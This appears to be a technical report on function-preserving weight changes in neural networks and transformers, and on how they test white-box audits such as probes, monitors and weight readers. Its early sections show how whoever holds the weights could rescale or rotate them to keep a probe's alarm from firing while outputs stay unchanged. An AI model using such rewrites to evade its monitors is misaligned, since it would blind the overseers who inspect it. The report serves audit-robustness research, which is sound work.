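# Function-preserving weight changes as a test of white-box audits and a way to defeat them

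## How can networks with different weights compute the same function?

A function-preserving transformation changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without changing the network's output for any input. Most common types of network allow some of these transformations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds and credits the simplest, reordering interchangeable units, to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). Much of the literature uses these transformations to study how networks learn. They also matter for inspecting AI models, because some inspection methods examine the numbers inside a model that these transformations change.

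### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as pixel values or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. This function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Weights and biases (often both called "weights") stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input.

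Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms of a residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Each vector is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

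Transformers alternate between layers of neurons like those above and layers of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each token. The match between queries and keys determines how much each token counts, and the head adds a weighted mix of the tokens' information to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

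### What inspectors look at

A white-box audit inspects a model's weights or internal activations, not only its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to full activations, weights and architecture, and describes outside parties' current access to model internals as highly limited. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different levels of access, from outputs alone to all the hidden layers. In these simulations, access mattered little for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently; more queries and a larger auditing model helped more. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports a model's answer to a different input. In tests on four large language models, initial access to hidden activations was crucial for detecting lies.

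White-box inspection takes four main forms:

- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a property from activations at a chosen reading point in the network, and a monitor is a probe or similar detector that runs while the model is in use and raises an alarm above a threshold, like the detectors of cyber-attack requests that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built and that informed the probes now running in Google's user-facing Gemini.
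- A circuit finding is a claim that particular neurons or attention heads together carry out a particular computation, though *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) warns that circuits and interpretations do not match up one to one.
- A comparison with a reference checkpoint sets the weights or activations of the inspected model beside those of a trusted saved copy and looks for differences.
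- A weight reader is a tool that takes weights as input and predicts something about the model, such as which image a small network encodes, the task that Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, used to test several of them.

### Two neurons, rewritten

All four depend on numbers that can change while the function stays put. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to see it:

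f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(x + 2)

The first neuron, A, has incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2. The outgoing weight multiplies the neuron's activation on the way to the output. The second neuron, B, has incoming weight 1, bias 2 and outgoing weight 1. At x = 1, A has activation 2 and B has activation 3, so the output is 2·2 + 1·3 = 7.

If we swap the two neurons, along with their weights and biases, the sum has the same two terms in the other order. Next, we multiply A's incoming weight and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4.

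| Version | Formula | Position 1 at x = 1 | Position 2 at x = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(x + 2) | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 7 |
| Swapped | ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(3x − 1) | 3 (B) | 2 (A) | 7 |
| Swapped and rescaled | ReLU(x + 2) + 0.5·ReLU(12x − 4) | 3 (B) | 8 (A) | 7 |

The output is still 7, and it agrees with the original at every other x too. A's activation has gone from 2 to 8.

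The rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so A's activation is multiplied by 4 and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. The bias must be scaled along with the incoming weight, as the derivation in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes explicit. If A's bias stays at −1, the output at x = 1 becomes 8.5. The factor must also be positive. With −4 in place of 4, A's activation at x = 1 is zero and the output drops to 3.

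Suppose an inspector studied the original network and set an alarm to go off when neuron A exceeds 5. This happens when x is above 2 in the original network, but when x is above 0.75 in the rewritten one. Inputs between 0.75 and 2 therefore trigger the alarm only in the rewritten network, although both networks compute the same function. The factor 4 was arbitrary, and a factor c moves the alarm threshold to x = 1/3 + 5/(3c). With c = 1/100, the alarm goes off only when x is above 167.

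The swap also causes a problem if the inspector's software identifies the neuron by position. Position 1 now holds B, which exceeds 5 only when x is above 3. At x = 2.5, the swapped network therefore fails to trigger the alarm that the original would have triggered.

Other non-linear functions allow other changes. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that whenever a change to the input of the non-linear function produces a matching change in its output, the next layer's weights can undo it. Any function that acts on each neuron separately and identically permits reordering. ReLU also permits positive rescaling. Tanh permits a flip of sign instead, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and sine permits shifting the bias by a whole period. If a layer has no non-linear function, its neurons can be transformed by any invertible matrix, so each new "neuron"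 can be a blend of all the old ones. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that rotating every matrix that interacts with the residual stream leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

The swap and the rescaling are both function-preserving transformations in the strict sense, because in exact arithmetic they leave the output unchanged for every input. Zhao and colleagues write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all x and all θ, where θ is the full list of weights and g is the transformation. The condition covers all θ because the transformation has to work whatever the weights are. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, call such transformations universal and distinguish them from accidental equivalences, which hold only at particular weights. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0 and bias −1 always outputs zero,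 and so does one with incoming weight 0 and bias 0, but no swap or positive rescaling turns one into the other.

A network's orbit is the set of all weight settings that a given set of function-preserving transformations can produce from it. If those transformations are swaps and positive rescalings, the two-neuron network's orbit contains both orderings of A and B, with any positive scale for each neuron. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, even without rescaling.

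An orbit does not always contain every network that computes the same function. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs account for all the duplicates. ReLU networks can have further duplicates that swapping and rescaling neurons cannot produce, such as networks that differ only in neurons that always output zero.

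A quantity is invariant if the transformation leaves it unchanged. The output, 7, is invariant, and so is A's contribution to it (activation times outgoing weight), which is 2·2 = 4 before the transformation and 8·0.5 = 4 after. A quantity is equivariant if the transformation changes it by a known rule. The list of activations is equivariant because anyone who knows the swap and the scaling factor can compute the new list, (3, 8), from the original, (2, 3). *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes the same behaviour in deeper networks, where reordering a hidden layer's neurons reorders its activations in the same way.

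The alarm rule with its threshold fixed at 5 is neither. At x = 1, its output changes from "no alarm" to "alarm". The old output and the factor 4 are not enough to predict this change, because an activation of 1 would also have given "no alarm" before the scaling and would still give it afterward. With the threshold raised from 5 to 20, the rule again goes off exactly when x is above 2.

A metric can stay the same under one function-preserving change and vary under another. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) examine metrics meant to distinguish well-trained layers from poorly trained ones using only their weights. They multiply one whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive factor and divide the next layer by it, and prove that this can push most of the metrics on their list above or below any chosen value. One metric, an exponent called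 α, does not change, because its standard estimate depends only on ratios between the eigenvalues computed from a layer's weights, and a common factor cancels out of those ratios. If each neuron gets its own factor, as in the two-neuron example, the ratios generally change, so α can change too.

The alarm problem also occurs in real language models. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a procedure that uses a model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. He changed the activation coordinates in five language models, in ways that a function-preserving transformation would produce, and kept the decision threshold fixed. The decisions changed at a median rate of 26 percent. Rerunning the procedure with new random seeds and the old coordinates changed none of 1,200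 matched decisions, so chance does not explain the result. The 26 percent figure applies only to this procedure, which is unusually sensitive to coordinate changes because it compares the data with a reference built coordinate by coordinate. Alternative scores that do not depend on rotations of the coordinates stayed the same and distinguished passages with the needed evidence from those without it about as well.

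### Exact rewriting and approximate imitation

Many other operations produce a network with different weights and similar behaviour. Retraining repeats training from a new starting point. Distillation trains a second network to copy the first one's outputs. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, often to change some behaviour and keep the rest. Compression removes weights or stores them with fewer digits. The resulting networks generally match the original only approximately, or only on some inputs.

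The two-neuron network can match a different network over a wide range of inputs without computing the same function. When x is at least 1/3, the expressions inside both ReLUs are non-negative, so the formula simplifies to 2(3x − 1) + (x + 2) = 7x. Someone who tests only inputs between 1 and 10 could replace the network with a single neuron, 7·ReLU(x), and find no difference. At x = 0, however, the original outputs 2 and the replacement outputs 0. Zhao and colleagues define these weaker relations separately, including transformations that preserve outputs on one batch of data and those that preserve only an average over a distribution.

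Cha and colleagues measured both kinds of change on small networks that each encode one image by mapping positions to colours. Their exact transformations changed the output by at most 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double-precision arithmetic. When they instead fitted separate networks to the same image, the networks agreed to 35 decibels on average, a typical difference of roughly 2 percent of the full colour range. They therefore treat refitting as a different intervention that generally changes the function.

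That first figure is not quite zero because computers round. Multiplying by 4 adds no rounding error as long as the numbers stay within range, because powers of two are exact in binary, which is why Cha and colleagues chose them as the main scale factors in their ReLU tests. Other changes leave small errors. In their image networks, the largest deviation rose to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ after rounding to single precision, and they report that a coarser 16-bit format can alter outputs substantially after the biases are shifted. A transformation that is mathematically exact therefore still needs a numerical check on the machine that runs it.

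Some papers use a very similar name for changes that preserve the function only approximately. Mason-Williams and colleagues call two networks related by their exact rescaling "functionally equivalent". They use "functionally preserving" for resetting a layer to its values from before training, or to new random values, when the network performs about as well afterwards. Of 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, many kept good accuracy after a reset of one middle layer, while α scattered far outside the range its proponents consider healthy. This is good evidence that α does not track accuracy, but weaker evidence that it depends on arbitrary coordinates, because the reset may also have changed the function on inputs outside the test set. The same ambiguity arises when a monitor goes stale after a model update, because an update usually changes both what the model computes and the coordinates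 in which it does so. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists this staleness as a problem in its own right.

An exact transformation removes that ambiguity. An inspector can rewrite a model, run the same tool on both versions and compare the results, which is a form of what software engineers call metamorphic testing. If a finding changes, it depended on the coordinates, since the function stayed the same. But anyone who holds the weights before an inspection can make the same kind of rewrite, choosing a factor like the 1/100 above to keep an alarm from triggering, and comparing outputs would not reveal the change.

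## Which exact weight changes does a transformer allow?

The exact weight changes a transformer allows depend on its architecture, but nearly all of them use the same algebra. If a network multiplies a vector x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, anyone can replace A with AM and B with M⁻¹B, where M is any invertible matrix of the right size. The vector between the two multiplications changes from xA to xAM, but the result stays the same because (AM)(M⁻¹B) = AB.

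A transformer usually has another operation between the two matrices, such as a non-linear function, a normalization step or a rotation that depends on the token's position. The trick then works only if the effect of M can still be undone after that operation, so each type of operation restricts the choice of M differently.

Vectors here are rows, Mᵀ is the transpose of M (rows and columns exchanged), and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.

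### Neurons in the MLP

A transformer's layer of neurons usually goes by the name MLP, for multilayer perceptron. An ordinary MLP computes φ(xW_up + b)W_down, where φ is the non-linear function. Each neuron has one column of W_up for its incoming weights and one row of W_down for its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders entries. Since φ treats every entry separately and identically, φ(zP) = φ(z)P, and therefore

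φ(xW_up P + bP) PᵀW_down = φ(xW_up + b) PPᵀ W_down = φ(xW_up + b) W_down

Llama-style models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which computes [SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up]W_down. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has a column in W_gate and another in W_up, and both columns must move together, because (aP) ⊙ (bP) = (a ⊙ b)P requires the same reordering P on both vectors. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 11,008 neurons per MLP (Bento and Seabra, 2026, *Gauge Quant*). They can be ordered in 11,008! ways, a number with nearly 40,000 digits, and every layer can have its own order.

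Rescaling is more restricted because it depends on the activation function. The two-neuron example relied on ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, a property that Zhao and colleagues call homogeneity and that LeakyReLU shares. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, lacks it. GELU(z) equals z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Scaling the input by c gives cz·Φ(cz), which for c other than 1 equals c·GELU(z) only at z = 0. For example, GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which is more than twice as large. The mismatch varies with z, so no fixed outgoing weight can correct it.

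SiLU has the same defect, but SwiGLU offers a way round it. As Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out, the up path contains no non-linear function, so we can multiply a neuron's column in W_up by c, divide its row in W_down by c, and leave the gate alone. If the neuron has gate input g, up value u and outgoing weight w, then

SiLU(g) · (cu) · (w/c) = SiLU(g) · u · w

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives this rule only for positive factors. The algebra also holds for negative factors, so a SwiGLU neuron's activation can change sign as well as size.

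### Rotating the residual stream

Each layer of a modern transformer normalizes the residual stream before using it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector x by its root mean square, rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the vector's length and d is the number of coordinates. It then multiplies each coordinate by a trained number, the gain. The gains prevent a rotation of the residual stream, because scaling individual coordinates and then rotating gives a different vector from rotating and then scaling.

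We can remove them first. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the gains. The next matrix W receives (x/rms(x))D, and

((x/rms(x))D)W = (x/rms(x))(DW)

so we can replace W by DW and set every gain to 1. Engineers call this folding. It is itself a function-preserving transformation, and it also runs backward: anyone can choose new non-zero gains and divide them out of the next matrices. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, mention this diagonal rescaling as a symmetry of every normalization layer.

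With the gains gone, a rotation passes straight through. An orthogonal R leaves lengths alone, so rms(xR) = rms(x) and

RMSNorm(xR) = xR/rms(x) = RMSNorm(x)R

Any matrix W that reads from the stream can therefore undo the rotation if it is replaced with RᵀW, because RMSNorm(x)R · RᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W. Any matrix that writes to the stream must add its result in rotated form, so that xR + yR = (x + y)R. After folding, the full list of changes is as follows.

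| Weights | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding E, and learned position embeddings if the model has them | Write | ER |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V of every attention head | Read | RᵀW_Q, RᵀW_K, RᵀW_V |
| W_O of every attention layer | Write | W_O R |
| W_up of every MLP, and W_gate if there is one | Read | RᵀW_up, RᵀW_gate |
| W_down of every MLP | Write | W_down R |
| Output biases of attention layers and MLPs, if any | Write | bR |
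| Unembedding U, the final matrix that scores the next token | Read | RᵀU |

All of these matrices must use the same rotation R. If one layer's output x were rotated by R₁ and the next layer's output y by R₂, the stream would hold xR₁ + yR₂, which is not a rotation of x + y. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) checked this in *ARO* by measuring the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution of a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation caused essentially no change, while giving each matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions significantly.

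Many older models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates before dividing. This subtraction can break the rotation symmetry even after LayerNorm's gains are folded away, although Gong and colleagues write that folding them away is enough. For example, LayerNorm without gains turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), and a quarter turn then gives (1, 1). If we turn first, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and LayerNorm gives (−1, 1), which is a different result. In Gong and colleagues' test, switching to LayerNorm produced a very small shift, which is plausible because the subtraction affects only one direction out of d. But their network was untrained, and a small shift doesn't make the symmetry exact.

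There are two exact solutions. The first is to choose an R that keeps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place or only reverses it, because LayerNorm removes that direction when it subtracts the average. The second is to subtract the average from everything that the embedding, W_O, W_down and their biases write to the stream, which doesn't affect the output because LayerNorm discards the average anyway. The stream then always averages to zero, and on such vectors LayerNorm without gains equals RMSNorm. We can therefore replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm and use any R, but this changes the model's code as well as its weights. We can move LayerNorm's trained shift, a vector β that it adds at the end, into the next layer's bias as βW. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the rotation holds strictly only for RMSNorm networks and that LayerNorm models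 need a rewrite first.

Some models save memory by tying the embedding and unembedding into one matrix, so that U = Eᵀ. Rotation alone preserves the tie, because RᵀEᵀ = (ER)ᵀ. Folding the final norm's gains into U breaks it, because U becomes DEᵀ while E stays the same. Unless those gains are all equal, the rewritten model has to store two separate matrices and no longer fits the original file layout.

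M must scale every vector's length by the same factor, so it must be an orthogonal matrix or a constant multiple of one. With any other invertible M, RMSNorm divides by a length that is wrong by a different factor for different tokens. The readers can apply M⁻¹ afterward, but no fixed matrix can correct an error that varies from token to token. Suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The vectors (3, 4) and (0, 5) both have length 5, but M turns the first into (6, 4), whose length is about 7.2, and leaves the second unchanged. After RMSNorm and M⁻¹, the first vector is 69 percent of its correct size and the second is the correct size. Constant multiples are slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a small fixed number inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

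Reordering the stream's coordinates is a special case of rotation that needs no folding and also works for LayerNorm. Wolanowsky and colleagues reorder the gains and shifts along with the other weights.

### Inside an attention head

In matrix form, a token's query is q = xW_Q and its key is k = xW_K, where x is now the normalized stream. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension d_h (how many numbers the query holds). Leaving out that constant, the score is

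(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

W_Q and W_K affect the score only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If we replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, the product is unchanged, because W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. For example, a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1) give a score of 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. If M doubles the first coordinate, the query becomes (2, 2), the key becomes (1.5, 1), and the score is still 5. The biases must change in the same way, so b_Q becomes b_Q M and b_K becomes b_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ.

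Sources differ on how much freedom this gives. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only orthogonal matrices because they apply the same matrix to queries and keys. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the inverse transpose to the keys, as above, so any invertible M works and the orthogonal-only list is too narrow.

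The second pair of matrices, W_V and W_O, determines what information the head moves. A softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one, and the head adds Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O to the stream. Because each a_ij is a single number, the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product. We can therefore replace them with W_V N and N⁻¹W_O, for any invertible N, without changing the output. With a head dimension of 128, N has 16,384 entries per head, which we can choose freely as long as N is invertible.

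Softmax leaves the attention weights a_ij unchanged when all of one token's scores rise by the same amount. In a model without rotary encoding (described below), the key bias b_K adds q_i·b_K to every score of token i, so b_K can take any value without changing the model's function.

Finally, an attention layer sums the contributions of its heads, so reordering the heads does not change the layer's output, as long as each head's W_Q, W_K, W_V and block of rows in W_O move together.

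The same cancellation applies to LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that many developers train instead of fine-tuning the whole model. An adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and Kim notes that replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves this product unchanged for any invertible G.

### What rotary encoding, shared keys and normalized queries rule out

The query-key algebra above assumed that nothing sits between W_Q and W_Kᵀ. That is true for models that mark a token's position by adding a position vector to its embedding. Most current language models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats every pair as a plane. In each plane it rotates the vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, quickly in some planes and slowly in others. For tokens at positions m and n, the score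 becomes

x_m W_Q Θ(m − n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

where Θ(m − n) is the combined rotation for that distance. With M inserted, the middle reads M Θ(m − n) M⁻¹, and M cancels only if it commutes with Θ for every distance. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with all rotations are themselves rotations combined with a change of scale. Since the planes turn at different speeds, M cannot mix them either. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, writes the remaining freedom plane by plane: rotate the query and the key by the same angle, multiply one by a positive factor and divide the other by it. At a head dimension of 128, this cuts the free choice from 16,384 numbers to 128, two for each of the 64 planes. Values carry no rotary encoding, so N can still be any invertible matrix.

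A reflection can change the attention score because it reverses the direction of the rotary rotation. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless states its theorem for all orthogonal 2×2 matrices, which include reflections. With query (1, 0) and key (0, 1) in one plane, the score at rotary angle θ is −sin θ. Reflecting the second coordinate of both vectors leaves the query unchanged but turns the key into (0, −1) and the score into +sin θ. *QuantMLA* (2026) gives a short proof of the correct version, which allows only rotations. Its implementation also follows each model's own convention for pairing coordinates, which matters because a rotation across the wrong pairs would change the function.

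Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. If the shared key changes by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, every query head in the group has to change by the same M. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key heads therefore allows 8 separate choices of M, compared with 32 in ordinary attention. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) works this out for scalar factors and confirms that they still cancel under rotary encoding. The value side follows the same pattern. Each group has one N, and the W_O block of every query head in the group takes N⁻¹. Query heads can swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap, but a query head cannot move to another group without its keys.

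Query-key normalization applies an RMSNorm to each query and key before the rotary step, which further restricts the allowed changes. The norm removes the overall size of a query, so we can multiply a head's W_Q by any positive number without changing W_K. But unequal factors in different planes now fail, for the same reason that a general invertible matrix fails on the residual stream: they alter the length that the norm divides by, differently for each token. The norm's gains also limit the allowed changes. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) notes that common implementations share one set of gains across all heads, so we cannot adjust them for a single head. Van Breugel and colleagues conclude that their transform is valid only if the norm has no gains. However, even without gains, rotations in each plane work but unequal plane scales still fail. A half turn works even with gains, since it only flips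 the sign of both coordinates in a plane.

### How complete is the list?

For a single attention layer, Tran and colleagues prove that if two rotary layers compute the same function for all inputs, they have the same number of heads and differ only by the transformations above: a reordering of the heads, a scaled rotation in each query-key plane, and any invertible matrix between values and outputs. An earlier theorem that they cite establishes the same result for attention without position encoding, except that the query-key side allows any invertible matrix.

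The proof subtracts one layer from the other, which gives a larger attention layer that contains the heads of both and always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with distinct scoring rules cannot cancel each other out, so each head in the first layer must have a matching head in the second, with the same scoring rule and value-output product.

The theorem requires every weight matrix to have full rank (no redundant columns) and no two heads to have the same scoring rule. Without the first condition, a head's W_V could be zero, so the head would output nothing and its queries and keys could be anything. Without the second, two heads with identical attention patterns could divide their combined output between them in endless ways. Tran and colleagues argue that weights violate these conditions only in a negligible set of cases. This is reasonable for trained weights, except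 in pruned models with zeroed heads.

The theorem covers only ordinary heads without biases, so it leaves out the free key bias, grouped queries and query-key normalization. More importantly, it covers only one layer in isolation. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Wolanowsky and colleagues come closest to a complete list for a whole language model, from embedding to unembedding, but they say that theirs is not the largest possible. Their list omits the rescaling of norms and neurons. They also define attention without rotary encoding, so their general query-key change does not carry over to rotary models. The list includes reordering the vocabulary, which preserves the function only if someone relabels the tokens to match.

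The known transformations can all apply to the same model at once. In the table, "stays" refers to activations at the point named.

| Transformation | Architecture conditions | Activations that change | Activations that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder MLP neurons | Same non-linear function for every neuron; gate and up columns move together | Order of neuron activations | MLP output, residual stream |
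| Rescale neurons by positive factors | ReLU or another homogeneous function; not GELU or SiLU | Size of neuron activations | MLP output, residual stream |
| Rescale up and down weights | Gated MLP such as SwiGLU | Up values, gated neuron activations | Gate values, MLP output |
| Fold or replace norm gains | RMSNorm or LayerNorm; the final norm requires untied embeddings | Output of the norm | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, neuron activations |
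| Rotate the residual stream | RMSNorm with folded gains and one R for the whole model; LayerNorm only if R keeps the all-ones direction, or after conversion to RMSNorm | Residual stream at every depth, norm outputs, attention and MLP outputs | Queries, keys, values, attention patterns, neuron activations, next-token scores |
| Change query-key basis | Any invertible matrix without rotary encoding; scaled rotation in each plane with it; one choice per group with grouped queries; narrower still with query-key normalization | Queries, keys | Scores, attention patterns, values, head output |
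| Change value-output basis | Standard attention; one choice per group with grouped queries | Values, and their weighted mix before W_O | Attention patterns, what the head adds to the stream |
| Reorder heads | Grouped queries: within a group, or whole groups | Position of each head's activations | Output of the attention layer |

Rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate that a probe on the stream would take as input, without changing any neuron activations. Rescaling neurons changes their activations and leaves the stream as it was.

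### Rotation as an engineering tool

Engineers use these transformations to make models smaller and faster, so an inspector may well find changed coordinates in a model whose developers had nothing to hide. The main use is quantization, which stores each number with only a few bits. Bento and Seabra explain why coordinates matter for it. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the spacing between the values that a vector's entries can take is the largest entry's size divided by 7. For the vector (8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the spacing is 1.14, so the three small entries all round to zero. A suitable rotation turns the vector into (4.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75), which has the same length but a spacing of only 0.68. The choice of coordinates therefore affects the rounding error even though it leaves the exact function unchanged.

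Three methods from 2024 established the approach. SliceGPT rotates the model's internal representation and then deletes rows and columns from the weight matrices. QuaRot spreads out extreme activations by applying random rotations that take little compute. SpinQuant learns which rotations work best. All three rotations preserve the model's function exactly, but SliceGPT's deletion and the rounding in QuaRot and SpinQuant change it.

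Bento and Seabra's method, GaugeQuant, learns the rotations during a short continued training run. It adds a penalty on large rotated activations, which updates only the rotations. The rotation between values and outputs is merged into W_V and W_O, so it adds no computation at run time. The rotation before W_down cannot be fully merged into the weights, because SiLU and the entrywise product act on individual neurons and a rotation mixes them. GaugeQuant therefore stores half of this rotation in W_down and performs the other half as an extra step at run time, so it changes the model's program as well as its weights. The extra step adds 3.2 to 5.1 percent to the MLP block's running time.

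The results are mixed. With 4-bit weights, perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, lower being better) fell from 11.16 to 5.45 on Llama 2 7B, against 4.07 for the original at full precision. Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on only a single window of 2,048 tokens. With 4-bit activations as well, the same model's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks fell from 60.39 to 59.40 percent. The control run is more relevant to exactness. A model with the same training but no rotations matched the rotated model's perplexity at full precision, as an exact transformation requires. The continued training changed the function a little, so the finished model is not in the original's orbit.

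Van Breugel and colleagues at Qualcomm merge query-key changes, value-output changes and a rotation of the residual stream into the weights. They also divide each token's stream vector by its size as the model runs. This doesn't change the next-token scores, because a final norm removes the size. But the divisor differs from token to token, so no fixed weight change could produce the same effect, and the division falls outside this report's definition of a function-preserving transformation.

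Kim examined eight public checkpoints and found that the paired matrices in their attention heads already had unequal sizes. Equalizing them took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Kim reads this as a sign that ordinary training leaves the coordinates arbitrary. The imbalance is modest, though, probably because of weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights. The penalty grows when one matrix becomes much larger than its partner, but Bento and Seabra prove that rotating the pair does not change it.

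## What does such a change test, and what do a pass and a failure show?

Software engineers often test programs without knowing the correct outputs. One way to do this is a metamorphic test, which checks a known relation between the outputs of two runs. For example, suppose a program computes sines and the tester has no table of correct values. Since sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, the tester can run the program on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

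When an inspection tool reports, for example, that three attention heads in a neural network together copy a name from earlier in the sentence, nobody has a known correct answer to check the report against. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

A function-preserving change tests whether an audit's claims about the original model agree with its claims about the changed copy. The two models compute the same function, so a claim about that function should hold for both or for neither. A claim about one part of the network should hold for the same part in its new coordinates.

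### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first used such changes to criticize a hypothesis about training, which looks for weights that minimize the loss, a measure of prediction error. The hypothesis held that networks at flat minima, where small weight changes barely raise the loss, predict better on new data than networks at sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a ReLU network changes the sharpness of its minimum without changing its predictions.

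The two-weight network f(x) = b·ReLU(ax) shows the effect. Its single training example should map 1 to 1, so the squared error is (ab − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function and fit the example perfectly. Raising b by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can push the largest curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, above any chosen value. Researchers later looked for definitions of flatness that such rescaling does not affect, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

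The same year, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied a similar idea to attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to a prediction. When an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is at fault, so the paper proposed axioms that any good method should satisfy. One of them, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs agree on every input.

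The gradient of the output with respect to the input satisfies this axiom because it depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it because they pass finite differences backward through the layers. Finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule, which makes the intermediate steps cancel for gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom.

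Implementation invariance applies even to networks with different architectures. That makes sense for claims about inputs, which both networks share, but a claim about a particular attention head can't satisfy it, because the other network may have no such head. A narrower requirement applies only within an orbit, where every head and direction has a known counterpart, so an inspector can convert a finding from one copy and compare it with the finding from the other.

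Two further tests come from work on saliency methods, which highlight the important parts of an input. One, by Kindermans and colleagues in 2019, shifted the input by a constant while leaving the network's output unchanged. According to Kim, some methods gave different results after the shift. The output can stay the same because the first layer's bias can absorb the shift: (x + m)W + (b − mW) = xW + b.

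Adebayo and colleagues ran the opposite kind of test in 2018. They replaced trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the model has learned, and the results of some saliency methods changed little. Their test can detect a tool whose results hardly depend on the model, while a function-preserving test detects one whose results depend on details that don't affect the function.

### Choosing a change and checking the outputs

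The most complete protocols come from Kim, who tests gradient-based scores, and from Cha and colleagues, who test weight readers.

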